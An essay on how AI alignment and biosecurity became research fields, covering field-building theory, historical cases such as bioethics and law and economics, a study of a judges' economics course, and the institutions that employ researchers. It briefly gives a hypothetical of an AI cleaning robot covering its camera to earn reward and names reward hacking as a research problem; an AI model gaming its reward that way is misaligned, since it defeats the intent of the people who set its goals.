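# How the research fields of AI alignment and biosecurity were built, and whether such field-building works

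## What a research field is, and what alignment and biosecurity study

Field-building is deliberate work to make a research field larger or better, rather than to do the field's research. Some funders call it capacity-building. In recent decades, people have tried it in AI alignment and biosecurity. In each case, a fairly small group decided that a serious problem had too few researchers and set out to find, pay and train more. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. It belongs to a wider field, AI safety, which also covers the evaluation, security and governance of AI systems. Researchers disagree about the boundaries of AI safety. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and limit the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents, and some definitions also include natural outbreaks.

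### The parts of a field

A research field is a group of people who work on a shared set of problems, with common methods, places to publish, jobs and ways of training newcomers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use a broader definition that includes any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject, whether or not it has its own departments. The first definition is more useful for building a field because it lists what can be missing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also explain that a field's borders affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and which people politicians treat as experts.

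A topic can have many papers and still lack a field. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used a program to sort 189,000 physics preprints posted between 1992 and 2015 into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. For each topic, they drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together. In quantum computing, the early network consisted of separate teams. Some of these teams joined into a loose, tree-like chain, which thickened until most authors belonged to one dense cluster. Twenty-two of the 50 topics went through all of these stages. The mechanical properties of materials did not. Like every topic in the sample, it had at least a hundred papers, but its authors stayed in separate groups to the end. They may well have belonged to other fields and met their colleagues there. Co-authorship is also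 only one part of a field, and these networks would not show whether anyone could get a job in the subject.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, offer an explanation of the joining-up. They think it happens once researchers share questions, concepts and methods, so that people who have never met can work together. Their measure is simple. If a field has $N$ authors and $E$ co-authorship links, the links grow roughly as

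$$E = cN^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that differ from field to field. The average author then has $2E/N = 2cN^{\alpha-1}$ links. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the average author gains collaborators as the field grows. In nanotechnology $\alpha$ was 1.36, so a tenfold rise in authors slightly more than doubled the links per author. The exception in their work was cold fusion, the supposed room-temperature fusion that other laboratories could not reproduce. There $\alpha$ was about 1: authors arrived, but the ties between them did not thicken. For a field-builder the lesson is that headcount can rise without a field forming. It is less clear that paying people to meet and collaborate would produce the shared concepts, since the causation may run mostly the other way.

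### Field-building, and two words used to justify it

Direct work is the research or policy work that a field exists to do. A virologist who tests a way of spotting a new pathogen in sewage is doing direct work, and an agency that pays for the test because it wants the result is providing ordinary research funding. A foundation that pays for a doctoral fellowship in pathogen detection, hoping that the holder will still work on the subject ten years later, is building a field. Someone who lobbies for a law on the sale of synthetic DNA is doing advocacy, which aims to bring about a decision and may not change the number of researchers.

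These activities overlap in practice, since a research grant often pays a doctoral student. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, lists the usual tools for building an academic field as workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. For building a community of advocates, he lists student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 regarded research on risks from advanced AI as a nascent field. The people building the alignment field later used student clubs as well, so the purpose of an activity is a better guide to its type than the tools it uses.

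The case for field-building usually rests on a claim that a problem is neglected, meaning that it gets few people and little money relative to its importance. Suppose two diseases each kill a thousand people a year and are about equally hard to study, but 500 researchers work on one and five on the other. The second disease is neglected, and a sixth researcher working on it will probably find easier unanswered questions than a 501st working on the first. This conclusion depends heavily on the two diseases being equally hard to study. Scientists sometimes leave a problem alone because nobody can see how to make progress on it, and then adding people may achieve little.

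The counterfactual impact of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a fellowship takes ten newcomers and eight of them later find jobs in biosecurity. If six of the eight would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added only two people to the field. It may have added fewer if those two took posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. Unlike the eight, the six can only be estimated, and most of the argument about field-building is about such estimates.

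### Frickel and Gross on how intellectual movements succeed

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) explain how new fields become established by treating a new line of research as something like a social movement. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. The participants know that they share a programme. Their practices go against what the surrounding discipline expects, so the movement is political in the sense that, if it succeeds, posts, money and attention go to different people. It needs organisation, and it eventually either fades or becomes part of the establishment.

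Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions. The first concerns how a movement begins, and the other three whether it succeeds.

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of their day. A break with the mainstream is risky, and established people can best afford the risk. According to a reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), one of their examples is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the dominant sociologist Talcott Parsons led to a new school, ethnomethodology.
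2. Success is more likely when conditions give the movement access to resources. These include research money, places to publish, prestige and, above all for the long run, secure jobs.
3. Success is more likely when members have places to recruit, meaning local settings where they can have sustained contact with possible converts. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and graduate departments all serve.
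4. Success depends on framing. Members have to present their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of the people they want to win over, including those people's picture of what sort of scholar they are.

In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He said good ideas are necessary, but the ones that succeed are those whose champions organise support for them.

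The theory has limits as a guide for field-builders. Frickel and Gross derived the propositions from case studies, including failed movements, and Frickel said in the same interview that, as a recipe, the theory was still under development. He also wanted systematic comparisons across disciplines and periods, because single cases do not generalise. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on explanation in social science, goes further and disputes the label "general theory". It argues that Frickel and Gross supply generalisations about helpful conditions, with little on how particular institutions and networks helped movements succeed. Each proposition also has the form "more of this makes success more likely", with no quantities, so a funder cannot learn from it whether ten fellowships would do more than one professorship.

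Even so, it predicts that neglected problems tend to stay neglected. A subject without professors has no doctoral students, and without students it produces no candidates for professorships. Senior researchers have no complaint about a question they have never considered. On this account, a problem's importance will not by itself draw researchers to it. An outsider who wants to change this should look for respected backers, pay for posts, get access to places where students choose their topics, and restate the problem in terms that existing researchers recognise. The theory may not fully fit neglected topics, because Frickel and Gross define movements by the resistance they meet, and a neglected topic may meet only indifference. Indifference is easier to overcome in some ways, but it gives potential members no opponent to organise against.

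### AI alignment

Alignment is a problem because designers have to specify what an AI system should do, and the system may satisfy the specification in a way they did not want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could cover its camera. Such errors are a nuisance in weak systems, but the field's founders feared that in systems more capable than their makers, these errors could be catastrophic and perhaps impossible to correct.

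Universities had little reason to study alignment in 2000. The systems it concerns did not exist yet, so researchers could not experiment on them, and computer scientists made their careers by improving what machines could do. Companies had a partial incentive, because products that follow instructions sell better, and they will pay for that kind of alignment. They have less reason to pay for research on dangers beyond the next product, especially when most of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers.

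The idea is much older than the field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 1950 to 2000 as a period of scientific speculation, with commentary by the mathematician I. J. Good and others. In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss the implications of superintelligent machines and the safeguards they would need, but nobody formed one for at least two decades. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, dates a second era from around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Online communities and research centres emerged during this era, and the vocabulary became more standard. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, which argued that such machines could threaten human survival. Two years later Dario Amodei and colleagues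 published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits with turning these philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. The agenda had five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising a system whose work is expensive or difficult to check), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

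What happened there fits Frickel and Gross's account. The 2016 paper described its subject as accidents arising from the poor design of real systems, which machine-learning researchers could regard as ordinary engineering, and by then the field also had the support of prominent academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But the timing allows another explanation. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) places the formalisation of AI safety in the mid-2010s, as organisations were adopting AI systems in practice. The framing and the machines improved at about the same time, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which mattered more. Some parts of the field also took longer to develop. As late as 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety had regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no independent conference.

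### Biosecurity

Biosecurity is concerned with the risk that someone releases a dangerous organism on purpose, or that one escapes from a laboratory. The same knowledge can often be used for both protection and attack. For example, vaccine designers need to know how a virus spreads between mammals, but an attacker could use that knowledge too. Contagious agents also spread far beyond where they are released, so carelessness in one country endangers others.

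That last feature helps to explain the undersupply. Prevention is a public good: people benefit when an epidemic is prevented whether or not they paid to prevent it, and a firm cannot charge them for that benefit. A vaccine against an agent that may never appear has few buyers apart from governments. Academic biology rewards discovery, and a scientist gains little credit for deciding that an experiment is too dangerous to run. Governments did employ people on the problem during the Cold War, but largely in military programmes and often in secret, which left few openings for civilians.

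The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Civilian research took shape later. In 1998 Johns Hopkins University set up a centre for civilian biodefence under D. A. Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox. In the autumn of 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and federal spending on biodefence rose steeply. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies proposed ways of reviewing biological experiments open to misuse. Debate over such experiments intensified in 2011, when two research groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and a US advisory board at first asked them to leave out the details. The Covid-19 pandemic then drew more public attention than any field-builder could have. Because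 outside events drove much of this growth, a rise in the number of biosecurity researchers after 2001 or 2020 is weak evidence that any field-building programme caused the increase.

### Established neighbours and a missing parent

The two fields started from different positions. Biosecurity grew up beside public health, virology and arms control, each with its own training, journals and employers. In H5N1 influenza research alone, Bettencourt and Kaiser count 66,629 authors between 1988 and 2011. They find that the co-authorship network joined up when it had only 18 authors, compared with 915 in string theory. Most of the influenza authors were not doing biosecurity, and laboratory biologists publish in teams, which connects a network early. But a programme seeking biosecurity researchers could look among people who already knew how to handle a pathogen or negotiate a treaty.

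*Studying People to Study AI* traces AI safety and AI ethics back to technology ethics, the social study of science and safety engineering, though none of these professions had taken up the question of how to control a machine more capable than its operators. AI research was the obvious field to take it up, but for years most AI researchers saw no problem to solve. The early participants in alignment therefore had to improvise what a profession normally provides. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found a community that worked through web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and that relied heavily on trust and reputation.

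Working alongside established fields also made biosecurity harder to build. Virologists and public-health officials already had their own priorities when they were asked to think about deliberate attacks, and they could reasonably see newcomers' proposals to restrict research as an intrusion. Alignment's founders had fewer established experts to persuade and more freedom to define their subject, but in 2005 a newcomer who fully accepted their argument would have had almost nowhere to study it and hardly any potential employers.

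## What earlier attempts to build fields achieved

In the mid-1960s, someone who wanted a career in medical ethics had about as few places to work as alignment's first recruits had in 2005. By the mid-1980s, American bioethicists had research institutes, a leading journal, a standard textbook and considerable influence over the law. Muehlhauser studied this and several other cases to find out whether philanthropists can deliberately create such growth. Open Philanthropy, which went on to make large grants in both alignment and biosecurity, wanted the answer mainly for its work on AI risk.

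He collected candidates from the organisation's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues and his own knowledge. He favoured cases that resembled research on AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and cases with useful histories to read. He read or skimmed more than 50 books. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly and everything else quickly, limiting himself to under ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He warned that his impressions of the fields he studied less were even more likely to be mistaken than his account of bioethics.

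His first main conclusion was that people have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. His second was that fields differ enormously in who paid for them, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. So a fellowship programme that does a lot for one field might do very little for another.

### Bioethics

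For decades American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics, which to them largely meant competently doing what was best for the patient. In the 1960s heart transplants and other new techniques raised questions that this approach did not settle. Research scandals did too, notably the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors saw these questions as a distraction from practising medicine.

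Muehlhauser relies here on the historian Robert Baker, who argues that from 1903 through the 1970s the American Medical Association left doctors to interpret its ethical principles according to their own consciences. The profession therefore had no collective answer when legislators and judges wanted guidance, so theologians, philosophers and lawyers provided it instead.

Foundations paid for these people to work on the subject full-time. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969, got much of its early money from the Rockefeller Foundation and John D. Rockefeller III, and more from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. It hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started the journal that soon led the field. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars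 and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders gave a total of $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

By the time government commissions and courts took up medical ethics, the bioethicists had done enough work to count as the experts. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of the Belmont Report, a federal statement of principles for research on human subjects. He and James Childress also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the standard textbook as medical schools began to require courses in the subject. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, and 15 didn't teach it. Publishers had produced no textbooks because there was no market for them. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course, and teachers who needed a book used Beauchamp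 and Childress's, so later generations of doctors learned the subject in the bioethicists' terms.

Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey, only 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model bill for setting them up, and 60% of hospitals had one by 1985, an increase that no foundation could have produced directly through funding.

Baker compares the United States with Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies but their professional bodies had kept their authority over medical ethics. The Dutch medical association itself negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. If Baker is right, the founders of American bioethics owed much of their success to a gap in authority that others had left. To judge how much the money added, it would help to find a similar centre that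 a European foundation funded but that achieved little.

By this reasoning, alignment resembles American medical ethics, because most AI researchers had not worked on its central question. Biosecurity looks more like the European case, since virologists, public-health agencies and arms-control diplomats already had authority over parts of the subject.

Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he says it is hard to be sure, and he thinks they were lucky in how much their grants achieved. He leaves open whether the change was for the better. The early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques, and the laws and rulings they influenced still have an outsized effect. Funders who support a field's first members may therefore shape its opinions for a long time.

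### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine has failed to save them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal, which Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s, to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. It also attracted little money or scientific interest. The US government spent heavily on research it called nanotechnology in the early 2000s, but it largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. The dense collaboration that Bettencourt and Kaiser measured in nanotechnology is therefore weak evidence about his programme.

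Muehlhauser noticed that both fields had similar histories. The advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got plenty of press. They were also dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, the cryobiologists and the chemists, whom they could most easily have recruited. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates got, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money. They responded by keeping the newcomers out. According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist and so not a neutral source, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed a professional society's bylaws to block new cryonicist members, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

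Muehlhauser first gives a simpler explanation, that the fields may have stayed small because their founding claims were doubtful. If nobody can revive a frozen body or build Drexler's machines, scientists were right to stay away, and less hostility would have changed little. He is very uncertain whether the hostility made any difference.

His other cases also count against a general rule that popular writing harms a young field. *Reader's Digest* published an abridged version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945, when the free-market movement that Muehlhauser calls neoliberalism was still small. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) sold millions of copies. When an Open Philanthropy officer asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal welfare movement what had first influenced them, more than half named the book. Popularity seems most dangerous when a field needs a particular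 group of scientists to take it seriously and the publicity gives them a reason not to. Alignment ran that risk because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a wide readership two years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning researchers an agenda they could recognise.

### The conservative legal movement

American conservatives who wanted to change the law in the 1970s faced law schools, legal-aid groups and public-interest firms that leaned left. Muehlhauser's account follows a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he thought was perhaps the best book he consulted. Conservative donors first paid for public-interest law firms organised by region. These firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited them. The firms also put much of their effort into reacting to liberal lawsuits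 and had little agenda of their own.

In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation, that criticised almost everything the movement had built. He wanted it to organise by issue, move close to Washington, depend less on business and compete for students in the universities. He also thought it should give up activities that were easy to count but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases. Many conservative foundations took his advice, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to a second generation of law firms. Two of those firms took a series of important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them, a record that none of the earlier firms came close to matching.

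This case is unusually informative because the same funders tried two strategies in the same field, and the first one failed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the courts also changed. Republican presidents appointed federal judges from 1981 to 1993, so a conservative firm founded around 1990 argued before more sympathetic judges than one founded in the 1970s.

Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, was an early success for the movement. It grew from work at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Much basic work was still undone, and Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". Henry Manne then built the field's institutions. He ran economics seminars for law professors, set up the first law-school centre on the subject and administered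 fellowships that paid for economics students to take law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts. From 1985 to 1989 the Olin Foundation and its allies spent at least $4.45 million on the field, much of it at elite law schools. Rival schools then felt pressure to follow.

Teles found that these donors funded many uncertain projects, stayed close to the people they backed and relied on their own impressions of them. They made little use of formal measures. He thinks that was sensible when the goal was to change the climate of opinion, and he may well be right. But funders who work this way leave little evidence to help others tell whether their successes came from good judgement or luck.

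Unlike most neglected subjects, the movement had several ideas that businesses stood to gain from, as neoliberalism did. Muehlhauser suspects that business money was the biggest single reason for neoliberalism's success, and he doubts that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without such beneficiaries. Preventing a pandemic or an AI catastrophe benefits almost everyone a little, so biosecurity and AI alignment are closer to environmentalism, which grew mainly on small donations.

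The John A. Hartford Foundation's work on geriatrics, the medicine of old age, suggests what a patient funder can do without a large commercial interest behind it. From the early 1980s to 2012, the foundation made 560 grants totaling $451 million. That sum is more than twenty times the upper estimate for early bioethics, before adjusting for inflation. The foundation trained doctors, nurses and the people who teach them. It also worked with grantees to add geriatrics questions to medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford, but he found it hard to say whether the money was well spent.

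### A two-week course for judges

Manne also taught economics to judges. This programme allows a better test than any of the histories, because judges took the same course in different years. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) compared judges' decisions before and after they attended.

The course ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998. Business and conservative foundations paid much of the cost, including a stay at a beachside hotel, and the teachers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. Any federal judge could apply, and Manne's centre admitted them in order of application. From 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places and moved late applicants to a later session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on the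 queue.

Ash and colleagues used about 200,000 published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1970 to 2005, and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts, starting in 1992. They left out judges who never attended, since these already differed from the others in both their decisions and their trends. Their comparison is therefore between judges who attended at different times. Suppose two judges sit on the same court, and one attends in 1979 and the other in 1984. If the first judge's votes against government agencies rise by ten percentage points more than the second's between 1978 and 1980, the method credits those ten points to the course. The equation is

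$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma Z_{jt} + X'_{ijct}\beta + \varepsilon_{ijct}$$

where $Y_{ijct}$ is the outcome of case $i$ before judge $j$ in court $c$ and year $t$. The term $\alpha_j$ removes the judge's permanent leanings, and $\alpha_{ct}$ removes anything that affected the whole court that year. $Z_{jt}$ is 1 once the judge has attended and 0 before, $X_{ijct}$ holds any other characteristics they adjust for, and $\varepsilon_{ijct}$ is what remains unexplained. The estimate of interest is $\gamma$, the change that follows the course.

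To measure economic language, Ash and colleagues started with a short list of typical terms, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They then used a program that places words with similar uses close together, and calculated how close each written opinion was to those terms. They took the other outcomes from judges' votes and criminal sentences.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
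|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals-court opinions | About 0.3 of a standard deviation in the short run; about half for the period before 1987 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Prison sentences, all crimes | Up about 6 percentage points |
| Prison sentences, crimes other than drug offences | Up about 8 percentage points |

These are large changes for two weeks of teaching. Ash and colleagues also roughly estimated the course's effect on the courts as a whole. In one small set of hand-coded cases, their lowest estimate was that attending raised the probability of a conservative vote on economic matters by 5 percentage points. About 40% of appeals judges attended, so the course could have raised the overall probability by about 2 points ($0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$). That would be a tenth of the rise of about 20 points between the mid-1970s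 and the early 2000s. This share is uncertain because the 5-point estimate is imprecise.

The results for votes against agencies have a more serious weakness. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, the judges' voting was already changing in the three years before they attended. Judges may have signed up because they were already growing more sceptical of regulation. The earlier trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out this explanation. Neither the language result nor the agency-vote result held when they gave equal weight to each case instead of each judge-year. The effect on language also disappears when the comparison includes judges who never attended, possibly because those judges were learning economics elsewhere.

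Some claims weakened in later versions of the research. In an early draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had taken the course, but by 2024 they found little evidence of this. Their 2022 working paper still reported that the course made judges more lenient in antitrust cases. The later antitrust estimates, based on only about 100 cases in the main analysis, are mostly too noisy to support that claim.

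Despite these doubts, it is reasonable to conclude that a short course can change how experienced professionals make decisions, at least for a few years. The study cannot measure longer effects because the judges in the comparison group soon attend the course too. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges because it is a rigorous discipline whose teachers had reputations to protect. The contrast with cryonics fits this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because they did not compare the course with one in another subject. The study is also a limited guide for field-builders, because the judges kept their jobs and heard the same kinds of cases as before, while a programme that wants a virologist to take up biosecurity, or a programmer to take up alignment, is asking them to change subject.

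### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money such a change requires. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives most of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also calls for work on topics it chooses. Scientists whose past work is close to a call can apply easily, while others have to decide whether the money is worth a change of direction. According to ACSH, an American group that writes about science and health, Myers used grant data from 2002 to 2009. He measured the distance between a scientist and a call by how much of the call's vocabulary appeared in the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. If scientists apply to distant calls only when the sums are large, their applications show how much money it takes to get them to change direction.

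Myers found that getting scientists to move even to a marginally different topic is expensive. His best-known estimate comes from a draft abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The elasticity of science* (2018). He estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure, so it is safer to rely on the general finding than on the $1 million estimate.

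He also changed his view of whether directed research is worth the expense. In the draft, its costs and benefits looked about the same as those of letting scientists choose their own topics. In the published abstract, he suggests that directed grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Targeted funding can therefore be worthwhile even if it is expensive to get scientists to change direction.

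Scientists apply mostly to funding calls that are close to their existing work. A foundation that announces money for a neglected subject may therefore fund people who were already doing similar work, and the field would then appear to grow more than research had changed. This also gives field-builders a reason to recruit students, who have less to abandon, though Myers studied NIH applicants, not students.

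His estimate applies more directly to biosecurity, which draws on the same biomedical scientists, than to alignment. A laboratory biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, organisms and safety approvals, while a machine-learning researcher can sometimes start with the same computers and much of the same code. This suggests that it takes less money to draw researchers into alignment, but concerns about reputation and lost publications also hold people back, and may do so just as much in alignment.

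### Why successful cases mislead

The histories don't show that the usual tools for building fields work. Fields that grew had workshops, fellowships and professorships, but fields that failed may have had them too. In a hypothetical example, funders give 100 would-be fields workshops and fellowships, and 20 take hold. Another 50 get neither, and 10 take hold. The success rate is 20% in both groups, so the tools made no difference. But a historian who studies only the 30 successes will find that two-thirds of them used the tools, and might recommend them to everyone.

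Open Philanthropy's wider programme of historical research was open to this error. Coefficient Giving describes its commissioned studies as analyses of "major philanthropic success stories". The cases listed in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* include the campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States, the passage of the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health-insurance law) and the fall in the price of HIV drugs. Such cases can show how a funder worked, but not how often the same approach fails. Muehlhauser did include cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but these are unusual failures because they survived for decades and were colourful enough to attract books. Historians are unlikely to write about a field that a few professors tried to start and abandoned after five years.

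Even when an effort succeeds, it can be hard to say what the funder contributed. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who wrote the study of the Affordable Care Act, reports in *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* that nearly everyone he interviewed was fairly sure philanthropy had made a difference, but nearly everyone also found it hard to say which grant had done so, or when. The more important a law is, the more groups work on it and the less credit any one of them can securely claim. People who worked on a law just before it passed also tend to get more credit in accounts of it than those who spent decades preparing for it, and field-builders usually do the earlier work.

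Credit is easier to assign when a funder creates a single organisation. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study* describes how officers of the Field Foundation thought of a new think tank on budget policy, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and asked Bob Greenstein, the only person they considered, to lead it. The foundation committed $175,000 in the first year and $150,000 in the second. Without the foundation, the Center would probably not have existed in that form, though somebody might have founded a similar organisation. The same reasoning does not carry over to a field, because a field has many founders and funders.

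Outside events make the problem worse. Neoliberal economists had spent three decades developing their ideas when high inflation and unemployment discredited their rivals in the 1970s. American environmentalism grew during a sudden change in public opinion. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of people who named pollution among the national problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Senator Henry Jackson devised the movement's most useful law, the National Environmental Policy Act, and the main environmental groups had almost nothing to do with its passage in 1969. They noticed only later that it let them sue federal agencies. Scandals similarly helped bioethics, and the anthrax letters and Covid-19 helped biosecurity.

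The preparation may still have helped. Without trained bioethicists, the commissions would have had to ask someone else, and without organisations able to bring lawsuits, the 1969 act might have mattered much less. Plausibly, field-builders fund preparation, and whether it is needed depends on later events. But histories leave out the people who prepared for a crisis that never came, so there is no way to tell how often such preparation proves useful.

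### What a fair sample would need

A fairer study would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the results. For example, a researcher could take every grant that several large foundations made between 1960 and 1980 with the stated aim of starting a new academic field, and check what each had produced 25 years later. Someone who did not know which methods the funders had used would judge the outcomes by counting professorships, journals, required courses and people paid to work in the field. This would give the missing failure rate for each method.

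A sample of funded fields would not by itself show what effect the grants had, because foundations choose subjects that already look promising. The sample should be compared with fields whose proposals narrowly missed being funded. If those fields grew nearly as well, the grants added little. The sample should also record the outside events that helped or hurt each field, and check whether the people a programme supported would have entered the subject anyway. Surveys of people who now work in alignment similarly miss those who tried to enter the field and gave up.

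Citron and Way's study of physics is a partial model, because they picked their topics without regard to fame or success. But every topic had at least a hundred papers, so the sample excludes topics that died out before reaching that number, which are the ones most like alignment in 2005.

The researcher would also have to decide what counts as failure. Cold fusion deserved to collapse, and a funder who had kept it alive would have done harm. Some subjects disappear as separate fields because a larger discipline absorbs them, which may be what their founders wanted. Drexler's case is harder to classify, because thousands of people now work on something called nanotechnology, but few work on what he proposed.

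## The institutions that employ the researchers

When a government commission wanted advice on medical ethics in the 1970s, it could write to the Hastings Center. A philosopher working alone on a foundation grant might have known as much, but would have been harder for officials to find.

Institutions can also offer long-term jobs. A grant to an individual usually pays for a year or two, and many people with families or established careers will not give up a secure post for that. Newcomers at an institution work beside experienced researchers, who can read half-finished work and point out when someone has already tried an idea. The institution's name reassures outsiders who cannot judge the research. Institutions can also get access to things that individuals can't. Since the early 2000s, American laboratories have had to register with the government before they may hold the most dangerous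 pathogens, and an AI company is unlikely to give an unreleased model to someone without an affiliation.

### Five kinds of employer

No kind of institution is best at all of this. The table compares the usual strengths and weaknesses of five.

| Form | Jobs and mentors | Name | Access | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Few permanent posts, but professors can supervise doctoral students | Strong with governments and the press | Laboratories and colleagues in other subjects; limited computing power | The host faculty |
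| Independent non-profit | Jobs last as long as the grants; small teams | Has to earn one | Whatever it can buy or negotiate | Donors |
| Company team | High pay and experienced engineers | Strong in industry; outsiders may suspect a conflict of interest | Unreleased models and the most computing power | Managers |
| Government institute | Salaried posts, usually at lower pay than in companies | Official | Secret information, and whatever companies or the law allow | Ministers |
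| Shared office or incubator | Contacts and office support, but few research jobs | Little of its own | Through the other people in the building | Its funders |

For alignment, the biggest difference is computing power. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, says that training a leading AI model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. No university department can afford that. But much alignment research examines existing models, and a company job doesn't guarantee access to the newest ones. Some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers nevertheless feel they have to join a company to study the best models.

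Biosecurity researchers more often need a licensed laboratory, samples from hospitals or sewage works, or an official's trust than alignment researchers do. Universities and governments can provide these, so biosecurity researchers have had less reason to build their own institutions.

Shared offices mainly help people whom someone else already pays. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI give alignment researchers from different organisations a place to work together. For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving asked people in the field what had most influenced their careers. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, named the chance to visit Constellation as one influence. Incubators go further by helping groups become organisations. One simple way to do this is fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity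 receives a new group's money and handles its administration until the group can do so itself.

### How alignment acquired employers

The first organization to employ alignment researchers was a non-profit, because no university or company wanted the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about advanced AI, but within a few years he was focusing on its dangers. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It could pay people to think about the problem full-time, but its name meant little to computer scientists. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

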